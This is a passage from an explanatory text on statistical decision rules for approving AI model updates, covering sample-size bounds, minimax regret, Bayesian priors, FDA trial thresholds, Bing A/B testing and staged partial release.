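*n* = 2 ln(20) / *h*².

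For a measured gain of 0.02, or two more good answers per hundred requests, the approver needs 14,979 comparisons (*n* ≈ 5.99 / 0.0004) before the lower bound is above zero. A gain half as large requires four times as many comparisons.

| Measured gain | Comparisons needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 2,397 |
| 0.02 | 14,979 |
| 0.01 | 59,915 |

Even with 15,000 comparisons, an update with a true gain of 0.02 has only about an even chance of passing, because its measured gain will fall below 0.02 in roughly half of samples. By the same inequality, the approver needs about 60,000 comparisons to guarantee a 95% chance. Calibrating the evaluator to a precision of 0.02 takes another 60,000 tasks, which human experts may have to grade.

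Much of the required sample size comes from assuming nothing about how scores vary. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the new version wins or loses by a full point on every task. The usual normal approximation reduces the requirement to about 6,800 comparisons in that case. If the two versions earn the same score on 95% of requests, it falls to about 340. Lonkar notes that bounds that use the observed variance can be tighter. Strong proof may therefore be practical for an update that changes few answers, but it requires many more comparisons when scores differ on almost every request.

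### Manski's objection and the defenders' reply

Manski objects that tests ignore the size of errors, and he also criticizes the conventional error rates. Clinical trials usually allow a 5% chance of a Type I error and a 10% to 20% chance of a Type II error, but the theory of testing gives no reason to tolerate more of one than the other. For example, if the update's true rate is 80%, the ten-request test rejects it 62% of the time, for an expected loss of about 0.125. The largest expected loss from approving a worse update is only about 0.001.

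People may also read a failed test as evidence of no benefit. Manski cites an early trial of the drugs lopinavir and ritonavir for severe COVID-19. Of 99 patients given the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of 100 given standard care alone. The confidence interval for the change in mortality ran from a reduction of 17.3 percentage points to an increase of 5.7. Because it included zero, the investigators reported that they had observed no benefit, and US treatment guidelines described the findings as negative. Larger trials later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths, but this trial could not have established that. Lonkar's separate category for inconclusive results would avoid the misreading, though the patient or user would still get the old treatment.

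Manski accepts that a clinician might reasonably put the burden of proof on a new treatment when standard care is known to work well. Standard care for COVID-19 was not known to work well in early 2020. For AI updates, the same reasoning supports a strict test for replacing a reliable medical assistant and a looser one for replacing a filter that attackers have learned to evade.

Requiring statistical significance can also make experiments larger than the decision needs. Investigators enrolled 1,939 melanoma patients to compare removing lymph nodes with monitoring them. When planning the trial, they accepted a 17% chance of missing a five-point difference in survival, which implies an expected loss of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Manski and the economist Aleksey Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep the expected loss within that limit, even after counting a side effect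 of surgery. An AI developer who dropped the demand for significance could likewise test updates faster and release more of them to users.

Armstrong and colleagues reply that testing does have a basis in decision theory, because choosing error rates implies a judgment about how bad each error is. A 5% significance level with 80% power is the right choice for someone who considers a wrongful approval four times as bad as missing an improvement of the size the test is meant to detect. An approver with other priorities can choose other levels. The planning formula also partly accounts for the size of the improvement, since the approver can set the smallest detectable gain at the point where an update would be worthwhile.

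This answers the objection that tests have no rationale, but it doesn't justify the usual levels. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers adopt these levels with little discussion. The fourfold weight also leaves out missed improvements smaller than the target. If losses grow with the size of the difference, the same 5% threshold implies a weight of about 102. However, a strict test may also discourage proposers from submitting bad updates.

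### Choosing how much certainty to buy

An approver can also treat certainty as something to trade against estimated gain. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, choose the option with the highest value of

estimated benefit − *k* × standard error.

If *k* is zero, the approver takes the option with the highest estimate. A larger *k* favors options with more precise estimates. Chernozhukov and colleagues set *k* so that the winning score is a lower confidence bound on the benefit of the chosen option. The approver can then report that score, and the true benefit will fall below it at most, say, 5% of the time. *k* must be larger when there are more options, because the best of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high.

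Suppose a developer tests two updates on separate samples. The first gains five points with a standard error of three, and the second gains four points with a standard error of one. For two independent estimates, 95% confidence requires a *k* of about 1.95. Subtracting *k* standard errors from each gain leaves about −0.9 points for the first update and about 2 for the second, so the developer releases the second, although its estimated gain is smaller.

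Chernozhukov and colleagues used simulations based on real experiments to compare their method with choosing the highest estimate. The table gives welfare lost as a percentage of the best achievable welfare. The "bad case" is the loss that each method exceeded in only 5% of simulations.

| Experiment | Highest estimate: average | Confidence method: average | Highest estimate: bad case | Confidence method: bad case | Keep the status quo |
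|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccinations | 7.9% | 8.8% | 32.1% | 12.8% | 52.6% |
| Vaccinations per dollar | 1.7% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| Informal savings | 15.9% | 28.1% | 33.9% | 41.5% | 66.4% |
| Alcohol and self-control | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 1.4% |

The confidence method had the lower average loss in two experiments and the smaller bad-case loss in three. It did worse on both measures in the savings experiment, where its caution kept it from selecting better options. Keeping the status quo had the highest average loss in all four experiments, though in the alcohol experiment its loss was only slightly higher than that of choosing the highest estimate.

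For a single update and an old version with known performance, the method reduces to an ordinary test in which the approver releases the update if its estimated gain is more than *k* standard errors above zero. A *k* of 1.645 gives the 5% test, and a *k* of zero gives the empirical success rule. Chernozhukov and colleagues say there is no universal way to choose *k*. They suggest showing decision makers the best estimated benefit at each level of uncertainty and inferring *k* from the option they pick.

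## Minimizing the largest possible regret

If each error counts equally and the test is unbiased, an approver who wants to minimize maximum regret releases the update whenever it did even slightly better than the old version in the data. They do not require the estimated gain to be several standard errors above zero.

Manski gives two reasons for judging rules by their maximum regret. First, the resulting decisions in practice respond to trial data, which a maximin approver usually ignores. Second, maximum regret has a clear meaning, since it is the most welfare the approver could lose by not knowing the true state. If this loss is small, the rule's expected welfare is close to the best achievable in every state on the list.

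Regret also puts harms and missed benefits on one scale, and the approver doesn't have to estimate how likely an update is to be good. Not needing that estimate helps when people disagree about the odds or the update is of a new kind. Manski points out that Bayesian statisticians, who assign such probabilities, have long struggled to explain how to choose them.

### Why the threshold is zero

Let θ be the true effect of the update on welfare, positive if the update is better than the old version and negative if it is worse. A test produces an estimate of θ that is normally distributed with mean θ and standard error σ. The approver follows the empirical success rule, releasing the update if the estimate is above zero.

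1. If θ is positive, the approver chooses wrongly when the estimate falls below zero. The chance of this is Φ(−θ/σ), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *z*.
2. If θ is negative, the approver chooses wrongly when the estimate is above zero. By symmetry, the chance is Φ(−|θ|/σ).
3. Expected regret in either case is |θ| × Φ(−|θ|/σ).
4. As |θ| grows, a wrong choice costs more but becomes less likely. Write *t* for |θ|/σ and φ for the normal density. Regret is highest where its slope is zero, at Φ(−*t*) = *t* × φ(*t*), which gives *t* ≈ 0.75.
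5. There the approver chooses wrongly about 22.6% of the time, so the largest expected regret is about 0.75σ × 0.226 ≈ 0.17σ.

| Size of the true effect | Chance of the wrong choice | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 40.1% | 0.100σ |
| 0.50σ | 30.9% | 0.154σ |
| 0.75σ | 22.7% | 0.170σ |
| 1.00σ | 15.9% | 0.159σ |
| 2.00σ | 2.3% | 0.046σ |
| 3.00σ | 0.1% | 0.004σ |

Suppose the approver tests an update on 600 requests, and the old version's success rate is known to be 60%. The standard error is about 0.02, so the largest expected regret is about 0.0034, or about one good answer lost per 300 requests. Expected regret is largest when the update's true success rate is near 58.5% or 61.5%.

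If the threshold were stricter, so that the estimate had to exceed some positive number, the approver would more often reject an update with a true effect of +0.75σ, and expected regret in that case would rise above 0.17σ. A negative threshold would lead the approver to accept an update with a true effect of −0.75σ more often, which would also raise expected regret above 0.17σ in that case. Zero is the only threshold that keeps expected regret at 0.17σ in both cases.

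No other kind of rule has a lower maximum regret either. If a fair coin decides whether the true effect is +0.75σ or −0.75σ, the best rule is to follow the sign of the estimate, and its average regret over the two states is 0.17σ. Any other rule has an average regret at least that high, so its regret must be at least 0.17σ in one of the two states.

The proof requires both states to be possible. If the approver knows that the update cannot lower welfare by as much as 0.75σ, wrongful approvals are less dangerous and the best threshold may be below zero. Opocher notes that the worst cases in this literature are often extreme distributions that are implausible in practice, and suggests recalculating the worst case over the states that remain possible after the data are observed. In the normal model, however, the worst cases are modest, plausible effects.

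A more serious limitation is that the derivation assumes large losses are easy to detect. Losses from rare catastrophes are hard to detect, so the figure of 0.17σ gives no protection against them.

### Comparison with ordinary significance tests

An update with no effect produces a positive estimate half the time. The empirical success rule is therefore a one-sided test at the 50% significance level, ten times the conventional 5%. The next table applies the same formula to stricter tests. Its last column shows how many times more data each test needs to match the maximum regret of the empirical success rule.

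| Significance level | Required estimate | Largest regret from approving a worse update | Largest regret from rejecting a better one | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | above 0 | 0.17σ | 0.17σ | 1 |
| 10% | above 1.28σ | 0.019σ | 0.64σ | 14 |
| 5% | above 1.645σ | 0.008σ | 0.84σ | 24 |
| 1% | above 2.33σ | 0.001σ | 1.26σ | 55 |

The 5% test almost eliminates losses from bad updates but allows much larger losses from missed improvements. Its regret is largest when the true gain is about 1.45σ, where it rejects the update 58% of the time. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, cutting regret by a factor of five takes about 25 times as much data. Tetenov (2017), in *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments*, reports the same two factors from calculations for trials with two treatments and success-or-failure outcomes. Manski and Tetenov found that,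 over a wide range of sample sizes and designs, the empirical success rule always came much closer to the best choice than common tests did.

At a 50% level, an update with no effect has an even chance of release. This does no harm if switching versions has no downside. If deployment takes staff time or disrupts users, the approver can subtract those losses from the update's welfare and require the estimated gain to exceed them. An even stricter threshold requires a reason to count harmful updates more heavily than missed improvements.

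### How small a test can be

The normal formula is an approximation, and small samples can require a different rule. In the ten-request test, the empirical success rule's largest expected regret is about 0.036, whereas the formula gives 0.026. The difference arises because the rule keeps the old version after a tie, when exactly six of the ten requests succeed and match the old version's 60%. If the approver instead releases the update after 43% of ties, the largest expected regret falls to about 0.027. Stoye (2009) calculated exact regret for such problems in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* and found that the empirical success rule was close to the minimax-regret rule in many cases but differed significantly in small samples and under certain designs.

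When both versions are unknown, the approver has to test both. *ELEVEN* (Schlag, 2006) shows that 11 tests are enough to keep the maximum error to 5% when outcomes lie between 0 and 1. The normal formula gives a similar figure of about 5.8 requests for each version, or 11.6 in total, if both success rates are near 50%. A 5% significance test would need about 25 times as many to give the same assurance.

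Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, apply this approach to planning trials. The planner chooses a tolerance ε and collects enough data to keep maximum regret at or below it. They suggest setting ε to the smallest difference that matters in practice. Investigators in a trial of blood-pressure drugs put that figure at 15 percentage points, and a study of an ointment to prevent infection after minor surgery used 5. Tetenov mentions a suspicion that researchers often choose such figures afterwards, to justify the sample size they could afford.

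For two treatments and outcomes between 0 and 1, the empirical success rule keeps maximum regret within ε if each treatment has at least

*n* = 1 / (2*e* × ε²) ≈ 0.184 / ε²

observations, where *e* is 2.718. With three treatments the requirement is four times as large, and with *K* treatments, for *K* of four or more, it is ln(*K*) / ε². By this formula, a two-way comparison needs 9 patients per treatment for the blood-pressure tolerance and 74 for the ointment tolerance. The same formulas give the following numbers of test requests.

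| Versions compared, including the old one | Requests per version for ε = 0.05 | Requests per version for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74 | 1,840 |
| 3 | 295 | 7,358 |
| 5 | 644 | 16,095 |

These numbers are enough, but often far more than needed. Like Lonkar's bound, they rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any pattern of outcomes within the range. For two versions and a tolerance of 0.05, the guarantee requires 74 requests per version, while the normal formula requires about 6.

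An approver may also want to decide separately for different kinds of request, releasing an update for coding but not for medical questions. Tetenov calculates that, to keep the overall loss low, the number of tests for each group should rise with the two-thirds power of its share of the population. If coding requests are eight times as common as medical ones, the approver tests four times as many of them. The smaller group therefore makes up a larger share of the tests than of the traffic.

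Dividing requests too finely can make the data useless. Manski describes a result by Stoye for a characteristic that varies continuously, such as exact age. If the planner assumes nothing about how the treatment's effect changes with that characteristic, a planner following the minimax-regret rule ignores the trial data. No two people are exactly alike, so one person's outcome can't be used to predict another's. The approver can avoid this by grouping requests or assuming that the change affects similar requests similarly, but maximum regret will then depend on that assumption.

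Exact solutions are available only under restrictive conditions. In 2025, econometricians proposed a numerical method that can handle unequal samples and several candidate updates. Like Wald, they treat the problem as a game between the approver and Nature. Their method uses an algorithm from 1951 that repeatedly looks for the states that are worst for the approver's rules so far, and for the rule that does best against the states so far. The average of these rules approaches a minimax-regret rule. The calculation gets harder as the sample and the number of options grow.

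### An unwanted option can reverse the choice

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that adding an option nobody picks can change which of the others has the smallest maximum regret. Suppose a developer submits update A to replace the assistant's old version, without knowing whether users will mostly ask for code or prose. The developer then also submits update B. The table gives each version's success rate and maximum regret, assuming that one version must serve all users.

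| Choice | Mostly code | Mostly prose | Largest regret without B | Largest regret with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Approve A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Approve B | 0.80 | 0.30 | not available | 0.45 |

Without B, the approver releases A. Adding B makes the approver reject A, because B raises the best achievable success rate for code from 0.60 to 0.80, and A then falls short by 0.30 instead of 0.10. The approver also rejects B, which has the largest maximum regret of the three. Chernoff thought a reasonable criterion should not let an undesirable option affect the choice among the others, and some later decision theorists, such as Ken Binmore, agree.

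Manski replies that Chernoff never explained why this consistency matters, and that a planner should care about whether the reversal reduces welfare. When the minimax-regret choice is unique, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. In the example, keeping the old version is better than A for code and better than B for prose, so it remains defensible. Manski also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that consistency axioms cannot settle how to choose without considering the context.

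The reply shows that the reversal need not lead to a foolish decision, but it does not prevent manipulation. Someone who wanted to block A could submit B even if they had no hope of getting it approved. The objection does not arise when the approver can only accept one update or keep the old version, because there is no third option.

### Average regret and unlucky samples

At the worst point for the empirical success rule, the approver loses nothing in 77% of samples and loses 0.75σ in the other 23%. The 0.17σ figure averages these outcomes, so an approver with an unlucky sample loses more than four times that amount. Someone who decides on hundreds of small updates may care mainly about the average, but it may matter less to someone deciding on a single large one.

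One response is to score each rule by a percentile of its regret. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* examines this version of minimax regret. Suppose the approver ignores any possible loss with less than a 10% chance and counts all others in full. The empirical success rule chooses wrongly at least 10% of the time whenever the true effect is no larger than 1.28σ, so its score is 1.28σ. In the 600-request test, this is about 2.6 good answers per hundred requests, compared with 0.34 when the rule is scored by its average regret.

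The larger figure may give the approver a reason to collect more data, but it does not justify a stricter threshold. Moving the threshold up or down by any amount raises the largest counted loss by the same amount, so a threshold of zero is still best. The percentile score is also flawed, because an approver who ignores losses with a probability below 60% could get a perfect score by tossing a coin instead of running a test. The coin is wrong only half the time, so its losses would be ignored.

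*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2022) averages the square of regret instead, which gives large losses extra weight and leads to partial releases. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that ordinary minimax regret can also require some randomization when even unlimited data of the available kind would leave serious doubt about whether the effect is positive or negative. In that case, infinitely many rules achieve minimax regret, so the approver needs another reason to choose among them.

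### When cautious and bold rules are both minimax optimal

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, raise a different doubt about the criterion. They consider a learner who must choose among several options using a fixed set of past results and cannot run further tests. Each option gets the score

average result + *a* / √(number of results).

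A cautious rule uses a negative *a*, which penalizes options with little data. A neutral rule sets *a* to zero and picks the option with the highest average. A bold rule uses a positive *a*, which favors options with little data.

Suppose the old version succeeded in 60% of 10,000 requests and the update in 55% of 100. With *a* equal to 1, the scores are 0.61 for the old version and 0.65 for the update, so the bold rule selects the update even though it did worse in the data. With *a* equal to −1, the scores are 0.59 and 0.45, so the rule keeps the old version. It would do the same if the update had succeeded in 68% of its requests, because the update's score would then be 0.58.

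Xiao and colleagues proved that all three kinds of rule are minimax optimal, provided *a* is not too large in either direction. "Optimal" here means that a rule's maximum regret is within a constant factor and a slowly growing logarithmic term of the lowest possible value. They conclude that minimax optimality is too weak a criterion for choosing between caution and boldness. The result also undercuts earlier arguments that cautious algorithms are best because they are minimax optimal, since bold algorithms are minimax optimal too.

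This does not contradict the derivation of the zero threshold, because the derivation compares exact values. The 5% test has five times the maximum regret of the empirical success rule, but the two count as equal in a result that ignores constant factors. The guarantee is also loose. With two options and 10,000 results for each, it allows an expected regret of about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. By comparison, the normal formula gives the neutral rule a maximum of about 0.0024 if individual results have a standard deviation of 1, as the theorem permits. An approver who hears that a rule is "minimax optimal" should therefore ask for the numerical value of its maximum regret.

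The cautious rule performs well if at least one good option has plenty of data. If every option's true value lies within the margin of error of its estimate, the option with the highest lower bound falls short of the best one by at most twice the best option's margin, however uncertain the others are. The bold rule instead performs well if all the worse options have plenty of data, because it then avoids them.

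Simulations with 100 options confirmed that each rule can do best. The cautious rule did best when the past data came mostly from the best or tenth-best option. The bold rule did best when good options had few trials and bad ones had many. With two options and unequal amounts of data, the cautious and bold rules were each better in half of the cases. As the number of options grew, the cautious rule did better in a larger share of cases, partly because of how the researchers generated the data. If every option has the same number of results, the three rules make identical choices.

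Xiao and colleagues also proved that for any rule that does well in one situation, there is another in which its regret is many times higher than necessary. They then divided regret by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value. By that measure the cautious rule is nearly optimal, while the neutral and bold rules can do arbitrarily worse. The measure favors caution because it is strictest when the best option is well tested. It is therefore much better suited to a mature product whose old version is already close to the best available than to a weak old version with promising, barely tested replacements.

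## Weighing benefits and harms by their probabilities

An approver who follows minimax regret reaches the same verdict whether most past updates helped or harmed users. A Bayesian approver uses that record to set a prior, which assigns a probability to each state before the test. They revise these probabilities when the results arrive, and approve the update if expected welfare is then higher with it than without it.

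### From prior to verdict

In the assistant example with two extreme states, let *p* be the probability that the update's true success rate is 90% and not 40%. Approving gives expected welfare of 0.90 × *p* + 0.40 × (1 − *p*), and keeping the old version gives 0.60. Approval is better if *p* is above 0.4. For any two states, the approver should approve if

*p* > loss / (loss + gain),

where the loss is what users lose from a bad update and the gain is what they get from a good one. Here that is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30).

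Suppose the approver starts with a probability of *p* = 0.5 that the update is good, and the update handles seven of ten test requests well. A good update scores seven in 5.7% of tests and a bad one in 4.2%. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the update is good by the ratio of these figures, about 1.35, so *p* rises to 0.57 and the approver releases the update.

| Successes out of ten | Probability of the good state, starting from 50% | Lowest starting probability that leads to approval |
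|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9% | 87% |
| 7 | 57% | 33% |
| 8 | 95% | 3.5% |
| 9 | 99.6% | 0.3% |

After seven successes, approvers with different priors may disagree. After eight, even someone who gave the good state a 5% chance would approve.

### Learning the prior from past updates

A developer who has released many updates can estimate the prior from their results. Suppose the true effects of past updates follow a normal distribution with mean *M* and standard deviation τ, and the test of a new update has standard error σ. The best estimate of the new update's effect is then

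(τ² × measured gain + σ² × *M*) / (τ² + σ²).

The approver moves the measured gain toward the average gain from past updates, which statisticians call shrinkage. A surprisingly good result is often partly luck, and the approver discounts it more when the test is less precise.

The best estimate is above zero when the measured gain exceeds −*M* × σ²/τ². If past updates lowered the success rate by one point on average, with a standard deviation of two points, and a test of 600 requests has a standard error of two points, an update must gain more than one point in the test to be approved. A measured gain of three points gives a best estimate of one point. If past updates instead raised the success rate by one point on average, the approver would release an update that did half a point worse than the old version in the test. The Bayesian is therefore stricter than the empirical success rule when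 past updates lowered the success rate on average, more lenient when they raised it, and in agreement with the rule when they averaged zero.

With four times as many requests, the threshold falls from one point to a quarter of a point, because the prior has less influence when there is more data. A fixed significance level does not adjust this way. In the 600-request test, the conventional 5% level requires a gain of about 3.3 points, which would suit a developer whose past updates had lowered the success rate by 3.3 points on average.

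### Test levels for 25 diseases

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, apply this reasoning to drug approval. Trials usually allow a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug, whatever the disease. The study instead derives a level for each disease from the harm that each kind of error would do to patients. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the model in a working paper with the same title:

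1. The drug either works, improving the average outcome by an eighth of the standard deviation among patients, or does nothing and has harmful side effects. Each possibility has a 50% prior probability.
2. Rejecting a drug that works costs each patient the severity of the disease. Severity is deaths plus years lived with disability, divided by the number of people who have the disease or died of it.
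3. Approving a drug that doesn't work costs each patient 0.07, the same measure applied to the adverse effects of medical treatment in the United States.
4. A larger trial exposes more participants to a bad drug and delays a good one for everybody.
5. The planner chooses the trial size and the approval threshold together, to make the total expected cost as low as possible.

If *d* is the expected result for a drug that works, in standard errors, the best threshold is

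*d*/2 − ln(severity / 0.07) / *d*.

For pancreatic cancer, the severity is 0.71 and the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes *d* about 2.83. The threshold is then about 0.6 standard errors, compared with 1.96 in a conventional trial. The next table shows results for seven of the 25 diseases. The last column applies the formula for two states to the same costs.

| Disease | Severity | Best test level | Patients per group | Probability of working needed for approval |
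|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 | 13% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 | 13% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 | 28% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 | 41% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 | 58% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 1.1% | 2,447 | 64% |

The usual 2.5% threshold was too strict for 20 of the diseases and too lenient for the other five, which were prostate cancer, diabetes, breast cancer, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and one other. Severity is low where good treatments already exist, so a patient with prostate cancer has less to gain from a new drug and about as much to lose from a bad one. In the published version, Isakov and colleagues give optimal thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

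The levels depend heavily on the inputs. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising the prior probability that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% would increase the best level from 27.9% to 51.2%. They used 50% because it fits the principle that doctors should be undecided between the two arms of a trial, but they call using 50% inefficient when regulators know more.

The harm assigned to rejecting an effective drug may matter even more. The model counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm, although few drugs remove all of it. If the drug would remove only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the same formulas give a level of about 3.6%, close to the conventional level. The study gives good reasons to vary the level by disease, but its figure for pancreatic cancer is much less certain.

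The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, which describes a prior as information available before the study. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) prefers this description to calling a prior a subjective belief. But according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the guidance's first approach to trial design is to calibrate to the Type I error rate. In a simple trial with one estimate, a fixed cap on that rate determines the threshold, so the regulator would approve the same drugs whatever the prior.

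### Brief tests of many ideas at Bing

Microsoft tests proposed changes to its search engine, Bing, by showing each one to a random group of users and comparing that group with a control group. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) argues that the best way to run such tests depends on how much of the total gain comes from rare, very large successes. An early version of the study, *A/B Testing* (2018), analyzed 1,466 experiments with an average of about 19 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for.

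Most changes had almost no effect. The measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the largest gain was 1.5%. Bing's engineers value a 1% gain at hundreds of millions of dollars.

A tail coefficient, α, describes how quickly effects become rarer as they get larger. Far from zero, the share of changes with an effect larger than some size is proportional to that size raised to the power −α. If α is 3, effects twice as large are one eighth as common. The 2018 version estimates α at 1.15, which makes them almost half as common. Azevedo and colleagues give a short argument for why 3 is the dividing line:

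1. A test with *n* users has a standard error proportional to 1/√*n*. If *n* is small, it can reliably pick out only changes whose effects are several standard errors above zero.
2. Adding up the gains from all changes above that cut-off gives a total proportional to *n* raised to the power (α − 1)/2.
3. If α is above 3, this power is greater than 1, so doubling the users in a small test more than doubles its value. A firm with few users to spare should then choose a few ideas and test them at length.
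4. If α is below 3, the first users in each test add the most value. The firm should then test every idea, even if each test has to be small.

With α at 1.15 the exponent is 0.075, so using 20 times as many users would add about 25% to the value of a small test. Similarly, in the full fitted model, a test with 1 million users captures 75% of the value of a test with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would have raised Bing's gains by about 18%, provided the extra ideas were as good as the others. That assumption is plausible, because in some areas engineers discarded about 20% of ideas after offline checks that seemed to predict real results poorly. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes a 2019 version of the study as finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of past gains.

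Fat tails also mean that the approver should discount small gains almost entirely but believe most of a large one, whereas with a normal prior they would shrink every result in the same proportion. The next table uses two priors from *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) for a typical test with 20 million users. The normal prior roughly matches the mean and variance of Bing's data.

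| Measured gain | Best estimate with the fat-tailed prior | Best estimate with the normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.002% | 0.011% |
| 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.04% |

Bing's engineers should release a change whenever the best estimate of its gain exceeds the cost of deploying it. If that cost is zero, Azevedo and colleagues calculate that the measured gain has to be only 0.47 standard errors above zero, much less than a 5% test requires. If the cost is equivalent to a gain of 0.01%, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors, stricter than the 5% test. A cost five times as large raises the threshold only to 3.61. A small cost has such a large effect because most of the modest gains measured are probably luck. The empirical success rule would be too lenient in all three cases.

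Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying the Bing results to newer products or other fields, where the tail may differ. Brief tests are also safe only if bad updates visibly lower the metric being tested. Neither a small test nor a record of past averages would reveal a rare catastrophic failure.

### When there is no record to learn from

The main objection to the Bayesian approach is that priors about rare or new harms rest on little evidence. Bing's engineers could fit a prior to more than a thousand similar experiments, but a developer releasing a model with new abilities has no comparable record. Suppose a release would bring one unit of benefit if it goes well and lose 10,000 units if it leads to a catastrophe. The approver should allow the release if the probability of catastrophe is below about 1 in 10,000. An approver who estimates that probability at 1 in 100,000 will allow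 it, while one who estimates 1 in 1,000 will refuse. Ordinary tests are too small to settle this disagreement, so the decision depends almost entirely on the prior.

In some problems, an approver who uses no prior can reach the same decision as a Bayesian with a particular prior. Manski shows this for a case in which users vote on an update and the old version gives each user a welfare of 0.60. If a share *v* votes for the update, the average welfare under the update lies between 0.60 × *v* and *v* + 0.60 × (1 − *v*).

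- The midpoint of this range is 0.30 + *v*/2. A Bayesian whose expected value for the update is the midpoint approves if it exceeds 0.60, which happens when *v* is above 60%.
- Keeping the old version could forgo up to 0.40 × *v*, and approving the update could lose up to 0.60 × (1 − *v*). The second figure is smaller when *v* is above 60%, so the minimax-regret approver uses the same threshold.

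The required share of votes equals the welfare the old version provides, so a better old version is harder to replace. Under majority rule, the threshold would be 50% no matter how good the old version was.

The two approvers agree because the midpoint is above the old version's welfare exactly when the update's largest possible gain exceeds its largest possible loss. In the assistant example without a test, the midpoint between 40% and 90% is 65%, so both approve. If the lower end falls to 25%, the midpoint is 57.5% and both refuse. This agreement may reassure people who distrust priors, but it also means that minimax regret leads to the same decision as a specific and debatable belief. The approvers no longer agree if they can release the update to only some users, because partial release can lower the maximum regret, while the Bayesian would still release it to everyone.

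A robust Bayesian approver uses a set of priors and guards against the worst of them. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach as lying between the Bayesian and minimax approaches. It is ordinary Bayesian analysis when the set contains only one prior and becomes minimax when the set includes every possible prior.

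Suppose the approver thinks the probability of the good state in the assistant example is between 0.3 and 0.6. The expected regret is at most 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14 for approving the update and at most 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 for keeping the old version, so an approver who compares these maximums releases the update. Releasing it to 60% of users would lower the maximum expected regret to 0.12. If the approver instead compared the lowest expected welfare, they would keep the old version, because approval yields only 0.55 when the probability is 0.3. Robust Bayesians therefore still have to decide whether a missed improvement counts as a loss.

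An approver who uses a set of priors could have reason to abandon an announced plan after seeing the test result. With a single prior, the best plan before the test and the best decision after it always agree. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues show that with a set of priors they can differ, because the worst prior for a whole plan may not be the worst one after a given result. The minimax rules that Lim and Park criticize have the same problem.

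Partial release can also be the best choice after the test. Suppose the approver thinks the update's effect under test conditions is equally likely to be a gain or a loss of one point, and that its effect in real use could differ from this by up to two points. An approver who minimizes the largest expected regret at that stage releases the update to 75% of users if the test result favors it and to 25% if the result goes against it. A stronger result does not change these shares, because the remaining doubt is about real use, not the test.

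For the release that might lead to a catastrophe, the decision depends on the upper end of the range of probabilities. If the range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected regret is up to about 10 units for approving and up to about 1 for refusing, so an approver who must decide for all users at once refuses. If better evidence lowered the upper end to 1 in 20,000, the maximum expected regret of approving would fall to about 0.5, and the approver would release the model. Instead of agreeing on a single probability, the two sides have to agree on the highest one worth taking seriously.

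## Approving an update in stages

An approver who must decide for all users at once could lose 20 good answers per hundred requests by approving the update, or 30 by rejecting it. Releasing the update to only some users reduces both possible losses and lets the approver learn from real use before deciding for everyone else.

### The share that balances the two regrets

Let *d* be the share of users who get the update. As before, the old version handles 60% of requests well, and the update's true rate lies between 40% and 90%.

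1. If the true rate is 40%, users with the update lose 0.20 on average, so regret is 0.20 × *d*.
2. If the true rate is 90%, users who still have the old version miss a gain of 0.30, so regret is 0.30 × (1 − *d*).
3. A larger *d* raises regret in the bad state and lowers it in the good one. The larger of the two is therefore as small as possible when they are equal.
4. Setting 0.20 × *d* equal to 0.30 × (1 − *d*) gives *d* = 0.6, and regret is then 0.12 in both states.

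The maximum regret is 0.20 for full approval and 0.30 for rejection, so giving the update to 60% of users is better than either. Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, derives the general formula. If the old version's welfare is *A* and the update's welfare lies between *L* and *U*, with *A* somewhere in that range,

share = (*U* − *A*) / (*U* − *L*).

Changing the ends of the range affects the share less than it affects an all-or-nothing verdict. Lowering the bottom of the range to 25% reverses the all-or-nothing verdict but only reduces the share from 60% to about 46%.

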